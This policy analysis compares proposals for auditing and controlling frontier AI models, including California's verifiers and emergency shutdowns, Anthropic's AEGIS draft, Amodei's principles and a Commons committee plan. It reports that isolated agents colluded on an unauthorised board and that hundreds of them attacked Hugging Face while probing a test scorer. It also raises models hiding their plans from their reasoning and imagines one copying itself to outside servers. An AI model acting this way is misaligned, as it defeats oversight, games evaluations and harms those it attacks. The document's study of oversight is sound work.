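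SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors called independent verification organisations, which must demonstrate their expertise to the state. Every year they must report their methods and funding sources to the state and its legislature. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, having had such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer might pay for an audit to gain this advantage, and would then have a reason to choose a lenient auditor.

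Few of these organisations can start soon. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for them and until 1 December 2027 to finish key work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed it. He also argued that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

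Anthropic had already promised to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI made the same promise. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's evaluators had begun work by late November.

Ordinary evaluators usually see only the model and the documents the developer selects. A reviewer with an employee's access could read the grader code, ask the engineer who wrote it what it does, and find incident reports that aren't in any system card. An evaluator would have needed that kind of access to discover Anthropic's grading error.

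The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the commitment excellent but doubts that companies have fully kept it. He writes that they give evaluators access, but less than employees have, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Since the arrangement is voluntary, each company can also decide what its evaluators may publish and can end their access.

### What METR learned from an attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave outsiders an unusual chance to study a developer's records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

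Hugging Face could study the intrusion on its own servers, but that would not reveal why the agents had attacked. An investigator needs the agents' messages and reasoning to learn that, and the developer holds those records. METR had no power to demand them, but it could investigate because they still existed and OpenAI cooperated.

Even complete access would leave some doubt. METR based its conclusion about the agents' aim on their reasoning, so the conclusion would be unreliable if training had taught the models to leave their plans out. An investigator also cannot see a log that the developer has withheld, but could look for gaps by comparing the developer's records with those of the company under attack, much as the FDA compared Ranbaxy's cleaning records with the log at the factory gate.

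### Who pays the reviewer

Evaluators usually work under contract to the companies they evaluate. METR's Rif Saurous told the California Senate in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

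Paying an evaluator the same fee whatever it finds does not remove this pressure. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer and thinks a harsh report would raise its chance of losing the next contract by 40 percentage points. The report would cost it $800,000 in expected income.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pool the money for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff,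 and to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control. If several groups have access, a group that leaves out bad news risks having another group publish it.

An independent audit can still be superficial. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, by contrast, worries that companies will test models for show unless strong legal requirements prevent it. Both problems arose with the Nimrod, whose independent adviser signed off reports it had not read.

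### Employees who know that a record is false

Suppose a manager signs a form saying that a safety review took place on 3 May, when none did. An auditor would see a signed form with a plausible date, and a timestamp from the same afternoon would not expose the lie. But anyone who should have attended the review would know that it never happened.

In October a committee of Britain's House of Commons took evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees said that commercial pressure, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from speaking up, according to SCL, a British technology law society.

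SB 53 protects safety employees who report a danger. The experts who advised California in November recommended extending its whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. A contractor may be the only person who saw how a test was run, and a former employee may be more willing to talk. Protecting more people also makes forgery riskier, for the reason given in the section on courts.

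An employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge, so a complaint needs checking too. If an engineer claims that somebody changed the grader code on a certain night, an investigator can check the claim against the sealed versions from before and after that night.

### The AEGIS Act draft

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, among members of Congress. Under the draft, developers could release models by default. They would test their models, publish the findings and have registered outside evaluators review them periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome.

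An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the federal government could suspend it.

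The government therefore has the burden of persuasion, and its case would be hard to make. Baker Botts points out that no AI incident disclosed so far has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The test concerns future risk, so the department wouldn't need to show past damage, but it would have to persuade a judge to expect something that has not happened before.

Amodei had asked for more in June. Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei urges stronger AI regulations to address serious threats* reports that he wanted the government to be able to block or deter a model that, based on a third-party assessment, posed "unacceptable risks". That standard could cover risks that are still far from imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt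 the deployment of dangerous models.

Anthropic replied that its draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and that Congress should adopt these policies. An episode in June also shows why a developer might want a judge involved. On the 12th, the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* reports that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. No systematic evaluation had found the model more dangerous than others. Access returned on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

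In that case Anthropic lost access to its market before anyone had proved anything. The AEGIS draft would require evidence and a court order first. Third Way, a think tank, thinks the government should instead vet all frontier models before release, so that clearance depends on evidence rather than on contacts with officials.

The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It could displace rules such as the annual audits in Illinois's SB 315. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that technology companies complain that differing state rules are too expensive to follow, while Democrats in Congress have largely resisted weakening them. Anthropic argued in June that preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws, should be "surgical" and apply only where a federal law covers the same safety functions.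 Whether this is a fair exchange for states depends on how strong the federal rules are. A state that gave up its audits for the AEGIS draft would still have outside evaluators, but could no longer set its own standard for them.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for federal legislation that goes further than the draft. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally, or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the model, and evaluators would work inside the company. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. The government could block training or use when a model's capabilities passed set limits without matching progress in safeguards.

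The requirement to assess training and internal use would cover activities that rules about releases miss, such as the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

The outline does not settle who would bear the burden of persuasion. InfoCom describes a power to block, which suggests the government would have to show that safeguards had fallen behind. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models, which suggests the developer would have to show it had met them. A bill would have to choose between these two versions. If nobody can measure whether safeguards have kept up, the model goes ahead under the first and stops under the second.

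The waiting period doesn't depend on any such judgment. For 60 to 90 days, the developer may not use the model to build a successor, even if it has excellent evidence that the model is safe. This gives reviewers time, but Andrew Yoon, of the safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks the periods are too short and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days. It has also delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

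Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but cannot see how to specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game, and he cites Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53. Bullock accepts much of the essay but thinks Anthropic's lobbying contradicts it, because the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted is the weaker October draft. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states largely free to go further, and he promised to make passing such laws one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes testing that promise by writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

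Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to judging models one at a time. They argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model could become, so regulators will give dangerous models a "stamp of approval". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would avoid such judgments by permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced development until federal rules are in place. Under a ban, a developer could not get permission, whatever evidence it offered.

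Amodei considers stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants tighter controls on chip exports to China to preserve the American lead, which would give companies room to be careful. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out.

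### The Commons committee

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) found ten gaps in British safeguards, including that safety claims are not independently verified and that developers do not have to provide evidence before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, but it relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. It cannot insist on seeing a model before release or act when its assessment differs from the company's.

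The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment. SCL reports that a new regulator, separate from AISI, could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban deployment, and suspend services already in use.

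This requires developers to provide the evidence, as drug law requires drug makers to do before a sale. Ministers would decide what risk is acceptable, which developers now decide for themselves. The companies told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

One possible advantage of separating the regulator from AISI is that developers may speak more openly to a testing body that cannot punish them. The regulator would then need its own access to evidence, or a clear right to AISI's. Otherwise it would know less than AISI about the releases it has the power to stop.

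The committee acknowledges that most of the advanced models come from firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it would struggle to inspect a training run in California. If a model's weights have been openly released, there may be nobody it can order to withdraw them. The committee therefore also wants an international convention, but says negotiations must not delay domestic rules.

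The government had not adopted the plan by the end of November. The minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told the committee in September that the full range of interventions was under consideration. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and said he wanted international agreement that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*.

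### California's November recommendations

On 18 November, the day the Commons committee's report came out, California's governor released experts' recommendations for a stricter system. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give state regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that was not independent or expert enough, and the experts suggested that officials might assign verifiers to developers rather than let developers choose.

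Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows, which would leave them less time to agree on a convenient account. They would also have to show that they can shut down a model. If a developer could not or would not contain a dangerous model, officials could order a shutdown.

An emergency order would require "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. "Compelling evidence" is not a usual American standard of proof, so a bill would have to define it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

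President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. Nick Maduros, the head of the California agency that wrote the report, responded to this general worry by saying that the state does not have to choose between safety and innovation. That is optimistic, because independent tests at every stage will delay some models. The stronger argument for the tests is that the state has few tools for acting before harm occurs. In the week of the report, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, but a lawsuit of that kind comes after the damage.

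None of the recommendations is law. Governor Gavin Newsom said on 23 November that his staff had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

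### One model under each scheme

Suppose a developer wants to release a model on 1 June. In tests, the model broke into six of ten simulated company networks. An outside evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that criminals would use the model to do more than $1 billion of damage within a year, but knows of no planned attack. The developer claims that no grader saw the model's chain of thought, but it has lost the logs for 5% of the training run.

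The table shows what would probably happen if each proposal became law. One proposal is a 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, it would bar a developer from putting a model on the market until the developer had shown the Energy Department that it complied with a federal evaluation programme.

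| Scheme | Who must prove what | To whom, and when | On 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS draft | The Commerce Department must prove an imminent catastrophic risk | A federal judge, before or after release | The model is released |
| Amodei's principles | The developer must assess the risks; who must prove that safeguards are adequate is unsettled | Government or licensed testers; the assessment comes before training or internal use | Depends on the limits and on who has the burden |
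| Commons committee | The developer must substantiate its safety claims | Independent evaluators and a regulator, before deployment | The regulator can delay the model |
| California, ordinary testing | The developer must meet state standards | A licensed verifier, from training onwards | Depends on the standards |
| California, emergency order | Officials need compelling evidence of an imminent threat or serious loss-of-control risk | A court reviews the order after it takes effect | No order |
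| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The developer must show that it complied with the programme | The Energy Department, before deployment | The model waits for the department |

Under the AEGIS draft, the case would depend on whether the risk is "imminent". A judge might accept the 30% estimate and still find that a risk spread over a year is not imminent. The evaluator might reach the same conclusion earlier and never send the Commerce Department an urgent report. The missing logs would not matter by themselves, because the developer does not have to prove how it trained the model.

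They would matter under the Commons committee's plan if the developer's safety argument relied on the chain of thought. The developer could not fully prove its claim about the graders. It could offer older backups, or rely on evidence that does not depend on the model's reasoning, and the regulator would have to decide whether that was enough. A strict regulator would block some harmless models.

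The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the clearest default against release, and it fines developers that ignore it $1 million a day. Dean Ball called the bill a "federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). The veto might be weaker than it sounds, because a full year of fines comes to $365 million, less than 4% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue.

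Suppose the model goes on sale, and in August it copies itself to servers its developer does not control. It has hurt nobody. California officials might order an immediate shutdown because of a serious risk of losing control. Under the AEGIS draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a judge that the escape created an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. If each court took three weeks to decide, the model would meanwhile stay in use under the AEGIS draft but stay off under California's order. Compared with the AEGIS draft, California's approach would reduce the harm from a developer's mistake but increase the harm from an official's.

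Every scheme that relies on a review needs a rule for when the reviewers run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline. If developers submitted ten models and CAISI had staff to evaluate only six in time, four could reach the public without a finished evaluation. A rule that made all ten wait would protect the public from an understaffed evaluator, but it would delay developers whose models were sound. It would also give those developers a reason to lobby for a larger evaluation budget.
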